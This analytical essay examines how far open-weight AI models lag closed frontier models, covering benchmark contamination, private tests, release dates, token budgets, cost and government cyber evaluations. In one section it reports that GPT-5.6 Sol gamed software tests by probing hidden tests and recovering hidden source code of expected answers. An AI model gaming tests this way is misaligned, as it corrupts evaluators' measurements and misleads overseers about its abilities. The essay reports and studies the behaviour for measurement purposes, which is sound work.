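CAISI's July results for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 fit the same pattern. Z.ai had described the model's coding ability as roughly between Claude Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's. CAISI measured 75.3% on SWE-bench Verified and 41.7% on PortBench, where GLM-5.2 scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6. Both scores are close to GPT-5.4 mini's. Z.ai's claim looks too generous, but that doesn't mean GLM-5.2 had seen the public questions.

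### Why lags are longer on private tests

In the widest comparison, the 17-benchmark study that used a grid of thresholds, open-weight models lagged by 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. At the frontier's recent pace, the difference of about four months corresponds to 4.7 ECI points.

If leaked questions and tuning were the whole explanation, they would have inflated open-weight models' scores on public tests by about 4.7 ECI points more than closed models'. The study suggests that developers of open-weight models filter out less benchmark data, tune more to known tests, or both. It speculates that the lag on real work is even longer, because developers also train on the general kinds of task that appear in private benchmarks.

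However, the two sets of benchmarks differ in other ways:

- **Subject.** The public set includes school mathematics, general knowledge and ordinary coding. The private set includes abstract reasoning, research mathematics and unfamiliar machine-learning tasks. All three benchmarks that the study classed as reasoning tests were private, and this was the category with the longest lag.
- **Who ran the tests.** Developers themselves reported about 70% of the scores on GSM8k, for example. Independent organisations ran most of the private tests. Developers usually choose favourable settings for their own models, and this could have helped open-weight models more.
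- **Harness and hosting.** Some of the public coding benchmarks accept results from different harnesses. Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret may run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes perform slightly worse.

Closed models may also have had an unfair advantage on some private tests. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath material, and ARC Prize's semi-private questions pass through the developer's own services whenever someone tests a closed model. If this exposure raised closed models' scores on either benchmark, the lag measured there is too long.

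The four-month difference is good evidence that the choice of benchmarks matters a great deal, but much weaker evidence of how much leaked questions and tuning contribute. Comparing the study's private tests with only the three public ones that Epoch AI ran itself could give a better estimate of that contribution, although those three cover only science and mathematics.

### Objections to private tests

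In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) attribute V4-Pro's low overall score in CAISI's evaluation to three benchmarks and criticize each one. CAISI estimated the CTF-Archive-Diamond score from a subset of the challenges, PortBench is private, and CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard.

They are right that those three benchmarks account for V4-Pro's deficit against Opus 4.6. Their objection to the ARC-AGI-2 scoring is the weakest, because CAISI used the same method for every model in its table, so the comparison is still fair. Their objection to the estimated cyber score is stronger, since CAISI gives no margin of error for it.

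Brand and Lambert also object that CAISI and Epoch use a simple harness instead of the products that developers train their models to work with. They argue that such tests make it look impossible for AI to port software to another programming language, although someone has already ported Bun, a large software project, by changing a million lines of code. Their objection is a reason to treat the scores as lower limits. It doesn't show that PortBench is too hard for current models, since GPT-5.5 scored 78%, or that a better harness would help V4-Pro more than its rivals.

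As an alternative, Brand and Lambert cite the ECI, on which the lag has stayed between roughly three and seven months since R1. The index is a useful check because it covers far more tests, but many of them are public, so tuning could bias it too. Brand and Lambert disagree about how much the benchmarks miss, and Brand thinks open-weight models are closer to closed ones in practice than Lambert does.

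CAISI's earlier evaluation of DeepSeek models, from September 2025, drew a harsher response. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford objects that nobody outside CAISI can reproduce or verify its private benchmarks. He calls the report "advocacy research" and argues that it was meant to protect American companies. Hartford develops uncensored models and strongly supports open source, so he has a stake in the argument too. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, about the May 2026 evaluation, also suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, noting that the gap on the Artificial Analysis index had stayed fairly constant while the gap CAISI measured was widening.

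CAISI's May report states that CAISI committed to its full set of benchmarks before seeing the results. If so, it could not have dropped the tests on which V4-Pro did well, and its average does include the three mathematics tests on which V4-Pro beat Opus 4.6. But one of the report's charts compares the benchmarks DeepSeek selected with only those CAISI benchmarks on which V4-Pro lagged. This exaggerates the contrast, so the eight-month figure from the full suite is fairer to use.

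Committing to a suite in advance also doesn't stop someone from choosing tests they expect to favour one side, so the critics' complaint about verification still stands. Outsiders can't inspect PortBench's tasks for faults like those in SWE-bench Verified. The concern applies to companies as well as governments. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on the risks of private evaluation, discusses companies such as Scale AI that keep some or all of their testing process hidden.

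Private test questions can also leak more easily to some developers than to others. In its July evaluation, CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro and ran them on its own servers, so the models' developers never received the questions. It ran the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services. The developer of a closed model, if it had access to that traffic, could in principle find the questions and train on them. Zhang and colleagues had the same worry about GSM1k, and although they believed that developers don't usually train on such data, they held back some extra problems in case they were wrong.

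There is no evidence that any developer trained on PortBench. If one did, its later models would have inflated scores and followers would look further behind than they are. Keeping the questions private protects against this error but may introduce another.

### How to separate the causes

The best test for leaked answers is to write a fresh version of the old benchmark after the newest model in the comparison has come out. The questions can't be in any of the models' training data, so an evaluator could measure the effect in months:

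1. Run the follower's new model on the old test and on the fresh version.
2. Run the leader's current and earlier models on both.
3. On each version, find the leader's first model that scored at least as high as the follower's, and calculate the lag.
4. Subtract the lag on the old test from the lag on the fresh one.

For example, the follower's model might match a three-month-old model from the leader on the old test, but only a seven-month-old one on the fresh version. If the two versions are otherwise alike, leaks shortened the measured lag by four months. Differences in difficulty between the versions matter less than they would when comparing raw scores, because they affect both developers' models. If the leader's models had also seen the old questions, the four months are the net effect of leaks on both sides.

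The fresh version needs to test the same things in the same way. When Scale AI introduced SWE-Bench Pro as a more contamination-resistant successor to SWE-bench Verified, the same four models led on both but scored considerably lower on the new one. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) explains that the new tasks were also harder and more varied. The drop in scores therefore can't show how much the models had relied on leaked answers.

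Recent benchmarks are an easier option, because their questions have had less time to leak and developers have had less time to tune models to them. SemiAnalysis used recent benchmarks to test AI agents and found that Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 overtook GPT-5.2 after six. GLM-5.2 also scored level with GPT-5.2 on CAISI's suite, which mixes public and private tests and includes PortBench, so the two approaches agree in this case.

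To tell tuning from real skill, evaluators need several differently designed tests of the same skill. New questions alone aren't enough, as the results from Chatbot Arena show. Evaluators could pair each follower's model with an older model from the leader that scored the same on the well-known test, then run both on tests that developers haven't seen. If the follower's models consistently do worse than the leader's, tuning is a likely explanation. The comparison of V4-Pro with GPT-5.4 mini is a rough version of this, and V4-Pro did slightly better on PortBench. But that is only one pair and one test, and GPT-5.4 mini was not a frontier model.

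Even then, a model with a real but narrow skill could look as if it had been tuned to the benchmark. SemiAnalysis reports that its staff prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work, although Kimi K3 may score higher on its tests. It attributes this preference partly to Anthropic's better products and largely to the limits of benchmarks. Results on actual work would help if evaluators gave both models the same tools and hid the models' names from the judges.

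Private tests would also be easier to trust if their owners published them after use. Scale AI promised to release GSM1k by June 2025, or earlier if three open-source models with different origins reached 95%. CAISI could do the same with PortBench once it has a replacement. Critics could then check the old tasks and rerun the open-weight models, while the new test stayed private.

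## Release dates and test conditions

Even with a private test that no developer has seen, analysts have to decide which date to count as each model's release and how to run the model. Either decision can change the measured lag by months.

### Which day a model arrived

A developer may finish a model, announce it, offer it to a few customers and open it to everyone on four different days. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, and Epoch AI lists both dates in its May 2026 table. o3 scored 147.3 on the ECI, so the choice of date affects the lag at every threshold up to that score that no earlier closed model had reached:

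| Threshold | First open-weight model | Lag from o3's announcement, in months | Lag from the first closed release, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 145 | Qwen3-235B Thinking (25 July 2025) | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| 146 | DeepSeek-V3.2 (1 December 2025) | 11.4 | 7.5 |
| 147 | Kimi K2.5 (27 January 2026) | 13.3 | 9.4 |

These three lags average 10.6 months with the announcement date and 7.0 months with release dates. The release date is easier to defend, because the score in Epoch's table belongs to the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April. Using the December date assumes that o3 was already as good when OpenAI announced it.

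Updated models cause a similar problem. Epoch's table includes the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, but gives its publication date as 13 May 2024, when the first GPT-4o came out. Using that date would credit OpenAI with the later version's score 6.3 months too early. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI notes that its comparison scores for older models come from the latest versions of those models. Those scores shouldn't be paired with the original release dates.

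Some models reach different customers at different times. GPT-5 Pro came out in August 2025, but developers couldn't call it from their own software through OpenAI's API until October. GPT-5 Pro was the first model to reach an ECI threshold of 150.1. The open-weight lag at that threshold is 6.4 months measured from the API date and about 8.4 months measured from the August date.

The date in a model's technical name can differ from its release date. The technical name of Claude Opus 4.5 contains the date 1 November 2025, but Anthropic released the model on 24 November. Counting from 1 November would reduce its measured lag behind GPT-5 from 3.6 months to 2.8.

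In 2026 the US government also influenced when some models became available. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), dated 26 June, explains that the government had asked the company to start with a preview for a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) followed on 9 July, the date that scaling01 uses for the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the family. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 on 9 June. According to Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, that model was unavailable to the public on the day of OpenAI's preview because of a US export-control directive. This temporary withdrawal doesn't change any lag, because time-to-match counts from a first crossing.

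Open-weight models can also have two release dates. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 but planned to publish its weights at the end of the month. If K3 counts as a Chinese model, its lag behind GPT-5.4 Pro is 4.4 months, measured to the announcement. If it counts as an open-weight model and the weights came out on 31 July, the lag is 4.9 months.

When comparing two companies' products, it makes sense to use the same kind of date for both. But preparation time starts when defenders outside the company can first use the closed model, even in a limited preview, and ends when anyone can download an equally good one. An analyst measuring it should therefore use the leader's preview date and the date the follower published its weights.

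### The lag between laboratories

Time-to-match measures the lag between releases. The lag between two laboratories would run from the day the leader had a model at a given level to the day the follower had one, whether or not either had released it. If the leader holds its model for *h*<sub>L</sub> months before release and the follower holds its own for *h*<sub>F</sub> months, then

lag between laboratories = lag between releases + *h*<sub>L</sub> − *h*<sub>F</sub>.

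If two developers hold their models equally long before release, the lag between their releases equals the lag between the laboratories. If the leader holds its model for four months and the follower for one, the lag between the laboratories is three months longer than the lag between their releases.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview is one of the few models with a known internal date. scaling01 reports that Anthropic's employees could use it from 24 February 2026, 42 days before its announcement on 7 April. scaling01 forecasts that Chinese models will match it 11 months after the announcement, which is 12.4 months after internal use began. Counting from February would make the comparison uneven unless the follower's model were also dated from internal use. scaling01 counts from April partly because the internal dates of other models are unknown, and partly because the version employees had in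 February may have differed from the one Anthropic announced.

The wait between internal use and release can be longer. In an 11-week investigation that ended in October 2026, METR examined confidential data on Anthropic's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the data covered three unreleased models. One finished training in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. When METR published its report on 5 November, the oldest had been finished for more than three months. METR also learned of an Anthropic model from 2022 that the company had never released.

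Time-to-match is counted from a release date, so a model that is never released can't be its starting point. Suppose the leader finishes a model in January that would score 160, shelves it, and releases another model at that level in July. If the follower releases a matching model in September, the time-to-match is two months, although the leader had a model at that level eight months earlier. If the follower releases its model in June instead, it appears to be a month ahead of the leader.

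Longer waits before release can also make the leader's progress look slower. If the time between finishing and releasing a model grows from one month to four over a year, that year's releases cover only nine months of the leader's progress. If the leader's internal pace were steady, its progress would look 25% slower from the release dates.

There is some evidence of this at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's scores, on the company's own version of the ECI, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Haiku 5.5 system card had given a figure of 1.7. METR attributed its higher figure to including newer, unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that a single jump at Mythos, with no other change in pace, could explain the scores of the public models but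 not those of the internal ones.

The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is small compared with METR's 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also warned that the index measures tasks whose results are easy to check, and that it might exaggerate the improvement. Outsiders can't examine the evidence properly because Anthropic redacted most of what METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help other developers go faster.

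scaling01 believes that US developers are holding back their best models, and that Chinese models would not seem to have caught up if OpenAI and Anthropic had released their next generation in July. That is true of the score gap and probably of the forward-looking lag. It would not have changed Kimi K3's backward-looking lag. scaling01 also suggests that US companies' more thorough safety testing could add another month to the gap.

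Measuring the lag between laboratories would require similar information about both developers. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report. All four companies are American, so an analyst with full access to these results still couldn't calculate a laboratory lag for Moonshot or DeepSeek.

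### Prompts, budgets and hosting

The conditions of a test affect both the leader's score and the follower's. These are the likely effects on the measured lag when the conditions don't suit both models equally:

| Condition | Likely effect on the lag |
|---|---|
| Evaluators use a prompt from the follower's developer | Shorter |
| The token budget is tight | Longer if the follower needs more tokens, shorter if the leader does |
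| Evaluators run the follower's model at reduced precision | Longer if its scores fall |
| An outside company hosts the follower's model badly | Longer |
| Evaluators switch off the leader's system-level safeguards | Longer than for the public versions |
| Evaluators don't tune their set-up for the follower's model | Longer |

CAISI ran GLM-5.2's mathematics tests with a prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, a short exact answer and a confidence score. Scores were 5–10% lower without the prompt, which would have reduced GLM-5.2's average on the three tests from 97% to about 87–92%. OpenAI's much smaller GPT-5.4 mini averaged 92% in CAISI's May results.

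Whether such a prompt is fair depends on why scores are lower without it. If GLM-5.2 solved the problems but gave its answers in a format the grading software couldn't recognise, the prompt corrects a measurement error. If a similar prompt would also have raised the scores of the leader's older models, using it only for GLM-5.2 understates the lag. An evaluator could check for this by running the older models with and without the prompt.

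Token budgets are harder to set fairly. A token is a word or part of a word, and a model working on a long task reads and writes millions of them. CAISI limits a weighted total of tokens for each task. Output tokens count in full, unique input tokens count at 23%, and all input tokens, including repeats, count at a further 2%. Repeats add up because a model rereads its earlier work at each step. Suppose a model writes 300,000 tokens and reads 20 million, of which 500,000 are unique. Its weighted total is 300,000 + 115,000 + 400,000 = 815,000. This is under CAISI's limit of one million for PortBench but over its limit of 500,000 for SWE-bench Verified.

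A fixed token budget puts models that need more tokens to reach the same answer at a disadvantage. scaling01 considers Kimi K3 less efficient in its reasoning than the US models, so a tight budget would probably lengthen its lag. A small budget can also shorten a lag. In AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. With a much smaller budget, GLM-5.2 would have looked level with Opus 4.6, and its lag would have been shorter. On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, the budget seems to have made no difference. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million on a larger set of tasks, each open-weight model was still comparable to the same closed models.

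Evaluators can make a model cheaper to run by storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16, which halves the memory needed for the weights but may lower the quality of the answers. CAISI used the 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its own users. To check for errors, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published results on GPQA Diamond and a mathematics competition. This makes a serious fault unlikely, but both tests consist of short questions, and a small loss of precision might matter more over hundreds of steps of software work.

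CAISI used its own servers, but Epoch's table lists some runs through Fireworks and Together, two companies that host open-weight models. If a host's version of a model performs slightly worse, the effect on the lag can be large. DeepSeek-V3.2's ECI score of 146.5 puts it 7.5 months behind the closed models. If poor hosting had lowered that score by one point, the first closed model at its true level would be o3-pro instead of o3, and the lag would be 5.7 months. Readers can't detect such a loss from the published ECI, because Epoch gives all of a model's runs the same combined score, even when their reasoning settings differ. Opus 4.6 has the same ECI in the table whether it ran without extended reasoning or with a 120,000-token budget for it.

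For closed models, the main question is whether to test them with safeguards on. CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards off. These safeguards are filters separate from the model that can block a request even if the model would answer it. The models themselves still tended to refuse harmful requests. Turning the filters off is right for measuring the most a model can do, but the public versions have them on.

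An attacker without special access faces those filters when using a closed model. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit-development tasks CAISI used to test safeguards, and an attacker can run it without any added filters. An open-weight model may therefore be the first to offer attackers a particular kind of help, even if it is months behind in capability.

Tuning the set-up to a model, which evaluators call elicitation, can also raise its score. AISI did no elicitation specifically for the open-weight models and thinks its results probably underestimate their maximum capability slightly. CAISI used the developer's recommended settings for GLM-5.2, including its maximum level of reasoning, but ran the software tasks with the same simple agent program for every model. A shared set-up makes the results easier to compare, while tuning it for each model gives a better estimate of what a determined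 user could achieve.

Analysts can misjudge the lag when they combine scores from different evaluators. CAISI's scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', which CAISI attributes to differences in prompts, software and token budgets. The best published score had reached 80.9% by February 2026, but the first model in CAISI's May table to pass 80% was GPT-5.5, released on 23 April. If an analyst took the leader's date from the published scores and the follower's from CAISI's tests, the lag at 80% would be at least two months too long.

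### How a scoring rule can move a match

Two evaluators can disagree about whether the same model behavior counts as success. An extreme case is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in which METR (2026) detected more cheating on software tasks than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. On one task, Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests, and on another it recovered hidden source code that described the expected answer.

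METR then estimated Sol's time horizon, the length of task it could complete half the time, under three rules. The last column converts the differences into months of frontier progress, using scaling01's estimate that time horizons double about every four months:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon in hours | 95% interval in hours | Months of progress above METR's standard estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
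| Counted as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 | 5 to 40 | 0 |
| Excluded from the data | 71 | 13 to 11,400 | 10.6 |
| Counted as success | Over 270 | Not given | Over 18 |

The scoring rule therefore makes a difference of more than a year and a half. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that, under the standard rule, Sol was about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos. Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of 12 hours, so OpenAI was 4.6 months behind Anthropic on the day of Sol's preview. If the cheating is excluded or counted as success, Sol was far ahead of Opus 4.6 and possibly ahead of every Anthropic model with a published time horizon.

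None of the rules is fully satisfactory. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate Sol, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the interval is so wide. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. It used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, which makes the two higher estimates hard to believe.

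Even the comparison under the standard rule is rough. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) gives the interval for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours and quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." By November, METR had not found measurement any easier. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in the full title of their update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

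An analyst should apply the same rule for scoring cheating to both parties, but this doesn't guarantee a neutral result. If closed models cheat more often than open-weight ones, counting cheating as failure lowers the closed scores more and shortens the measured open-weight lag. METR also believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can influence how often models cheat, so two evaluators with the same scoring rule could still get different lags.

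### The cost of a match

Two models with equal scores can differ greatly in running cost. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, about 2.5 times as much. The costs of V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 differed about 45-fold. AISI based these figures on the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models through other hosts, so the real costs may have differed.

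The same number of tokens can also cost very different amounts. A 100-million-token attempt at one of AISI's simulated attacks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus 4.5, an attacker could make 71 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro is less capable than Opus 4.5 and didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the cyber frontier. But its low price helps when a task allows retries and success is easy to recognise. If V4-Pro had a 5% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts were independent, it would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 44 attempts. A test that gives both models the same number of attempts doesn't measure this advantage.

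We can include cost by adding a limit to the definition of a first crossing. Let *t*(*s*, *c*) be the first date on which a party can reach score *s* for at most *c* dollars per task. The lag at that limit is

*t*<sub>F</sub>(*s*, *c*) − *t*<sub>L</sub>(*s*, *c*).

On the tasks that both V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 solved every time, V4-Pro is five months behind if the limit is $20 per task. If the limit is $1, V4-Pro qualifies at $0.28 and Opus 4.5 doesn't qualify at all. Between those two models, the order is reversed. (Another closed model might have met the $1 limit earlier, so this doesn't establish that open-weight models were first.)

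The follower's price advantage over the model it matched may also overstate its advantage over the leader's current products, because the leader may have released a smaller model with a similar score by the time the follower catches up. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, scored 148.7 on the ECI, slightly above the 148.2 that Kimi K2.5 reached in January. A buyer choosing between closed and open-weight models in April would have compared K2.5's price with GPT-5.4 mini's, not with the much older GPT-5's.

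In other cases, the follower matches a score only by using more computing power. scaling01 argues that the ECI lag for Kimi K3 is too short because it doesn't account for the model's size (2.8 trillion parameters), the efficiency of its reasoning or the true cost of serving it. If a follower's model needs three times as much computing power for each task, the same chips can complete only a third as many tasks. A country with fewer or older chips could therefore match the leader's best score and still be unable to use its model on the same scale.

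Prices are a poor guide to this difference because they also depend on profit margins, subsidies and competition. A better comparison would use computing power per task, but developers of closed models rarely publish the figures needed to calculate it. The advertised price is still the relevant cost for a buyer.

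## Different lags for the same pair

Every published lag depends on a benchmark, a threshold, two dates and a set of test conditions, and careful evaluators choose these differently. The results can be far apart, as they were for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Within about five weeks of its release on 16 June 2026, its developer, an independent analyst and two government institutes had compared it with closed models. The last column gives each closed model's ECI in the data Epoch AI used in September 2026, where GLM-5.2 scored 152.0.

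| Measure | Closed model at GLM-5.2's level | Lag in months | That model's ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's claim about coding | Between Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.7 | 0.6 to 2.0 | 157.7 and 155.9 |
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 | 156.5 |
| AISI's narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4.3 | 155.0 and 156.2 |
| CAISI's cyber scale | Opus 4.6 | 4.3 | 155.0 |
| CAISI's overall scale | GPT-5.2 | 6.2 | 153.3 |
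| AISI's cyber ranges | Opus 4.5 | 6.7 | 150.0 |
| ECI | Gemini 3 Pro | 6.9 | 153.1 |

Z.ai's claim gives the shortest lag, but it covers only coding and compares GLM-5.2 with just two Anthropic models. Mythos Preview, from 7 April, beat Opus 4.8 on both of CAISI's software benchmarks, so a model that performs between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 would still be at least 2.3 months behind closed models as a group.

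The claim has some independent support. Tom's Hardware reports in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* that vals.ai ran many models with the same harness on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding benchmark. GLM-5.2 scored within a point of Opus 4.7 and about four points below Opus 4.8. But on PortBench, CAISI's private software test, GLM-5.2 scored well below Opus 4.6, so the lag on that test is at least 4.3 months.

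### AISI's two kinds of cyber test

AISI's published range of 4 to 7 months combines two results. The shorter lag comes from narrow tasks, which each test one skill, such as finding a vulnerability, reverse engineering, attacking a website or breaking cryptography. AISI used 70 of its 96 tasks so it could include older models in the comparison. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

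| Level | Who could typically solve the tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Someone with a technical background but little cyber experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | Someone with 1 to 3 years' experience | 25 |
| Practitioner | Someone with 3 to 10 years' experience | 19 |
| Expert | Someone with 10 or more years' experience | 8 |

At all four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released on 5 February. The evidence is weakest at the expert level, where a single task is worth 12.5 percentage points.

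DeepSeek's V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Clark read the same chart as placing V4-Pro between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. That placement gives an adjacent-model bracket of 5.0 to 8.5 months, although the ordinary time-to-match could still be five months.

The longer lag comes from AISI's cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish on its own. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across four subnets and about 20 hosts. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for it. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, and AISI averaged the number of steps completed. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was 6.7 months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Results on AISI's other ranges were broadly similar.

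AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence. It has fewer ranges than narrow tasks, and the number of steps a model completes doesn't show whether it stopped because it lacked the cyber skill for the next step or because it couldn't keep a long plan going.

The order of the steps adds to this problem, because one hard step can decide the result. Suppose two models can fail only at the twelfth step. A model with a 10% chance of passing it would complete 13.1 steps on average, and a model with a 60% chance would complete 23.6. A difference in one skill would then look like a gap of more than ten steps. Repeating the range makes the averages more precise but doesn't remove this effect, because every run includes the same hard step.

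CAISI's cyber scale supports the shorter lag. CAISI used its own set-up and different tests, including ExploitBench, CTF-Archive-Diamond and two older benchmarks, and also found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6. This agreement makes 4.3 months the most reliable estimate in the table. The range "4 to 7 months" describes two separate test results rather than an error range, so it would be a mistake to take the midpoint of 5.5 months, which neither test gave.

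The ranges are still closer to a real attack in length, so the 6.7-month lag may matter more to someone worried about attacks that a model carries out alone. But they are easier than a real attack because they have no active defenders or defensive software, and a model is not penalized for setting off an alert.

### Kimi K3: from one month to more than seven

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, a month after GLM-5.2 came out, and published the model's results on 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 also compared K3 with US models on the Artificial Analysis index, the ECI and FrontierMath. Artificial Analysis's *Kimi K3* (2026) adds a result from AA-Briefcase, a private test in which models produce spreadsheets and other office work from thousands of input files.

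| Measure | K3's position | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's 35 benchmarks | Behind Fable 5 on most, ahead of Opus 4.8 on most | 1.2 |
| AA-Briefcase | Second to Fable 5 | 1.2 |
| Artificial Analysis index | Between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| ECI | Between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| FrontierMath | Below GPT-5.2 Pro | At least 7.1 |

The ECI bracket was first based on scaling01's preliminary score of 155.5 for K3. Epoch's own score of 157.3 falls between the same two closed models but puts K3 about halfway between them, which reduces the interpolated lag from 5.3 months to 4.9.

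The result on the Artificial Analysis index is sensitive to small differences in score. Artificial Analysis describes K3's score of 57 as comparable to those of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April, so if it had scored at least as high as K3, the lag would be 2.8 months instead of 1.2.

Moonshot's choice of benchmarks also favours some abilities over others. Twenty-four of the 35 benchmarks test vision or agentic work. None tests cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or the use of very long documents, and scaling01 found no serious mathematics benchmark among them. scaling01 accepts that K3 is comparable to the US frontier at coding, but not that it is better overall than Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

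AISI and CAISI filled part of this gap with a joint evaluation. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published preliminary results on 23 July and updated them on 12 August. They could run only a few cyber tests because of the way K3 was hosted. They reported results for ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and for The Last Ones. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the exact ExploitBench scores:

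| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Strongest US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Flaws turned into full control (arbitrary code execution) | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average steps on The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

K3 completed the whole simulated attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had completed it six and seven times. With so few attempts, K3's true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. K3's place on CAISI's cyber scale is also uncertain because it comes from ExploitBench alone.

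The joint evaluation doesn't include a lag in months or identify a closed model at K3's level, but the institutes' other results allow a rough estimate. K3 did better than GLM-5.2, which CAISI had found level with Opus 4.6 on cyber, so K3's lag was probably under 5.3 months. K3 also scored far below the 57% that Mythos Preview reached on ExploitBench in CAISI's July report, so K3's lag was at least 3.3 months.

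That estimate overlaps with K3's lag on the ECI, so K3 may be no further behind on cyber than it is in general. Its cyber scores look poor beside those of the best US models partly because those models had just improved unusually fast. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on cyber benchmarks. After such a jump, a follower with an ordinary backward-looking lag will still have an unusually large score gap.

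The Decoder proposes another explanation for the large score gap. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so K3 would have learned little about hacking from those outputs. This could be true, but the score gap is weak evidence for it when the lag in months looks ordinary.

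### Epoch's single-domain lags and newer estimates

In autumn 2026 Epoch AI measured the lag of open-weight models in two narrow areas. The first result, from 23 September, put them about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about 60 photos from three furniture builds. If the photos count equally, a score of 50% on a test this small has a sampling error of about six percentage points. The best score rose by 52 points in ten months, and at that rate the error equals a little over a month of progress.

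On 16 October Epoch published Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which reports that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's Cyber ECI, matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. At launch, the Cyber ECI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test the ability to build exploits.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that Z.ai would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to strengthen the model's safeguards. The headline compared the model with US AI in general, but GLM-5.3 can't have matched Mythos Preview on Epoch's index. If it had, its lag would have been about four months on the day Z.ai announced it.

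Epoch's result is also hard to reconcile with the summer's tests of GLM-5.2. Six to seven months before GLM-5.3's announcement is mid-January to mid-February, when Opus 4.6 was released. But AISI and CAISI had found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was already level with Opus 4.6. Z.ai probably made some progress on cyber in the two months between its models, especially as it had trained GLM-5.3 specifically for such work. More likely, open-weight models do worse on the exploit-building tests in Epoch's index than on the wider mix of skills in AISI's narrow tasks.

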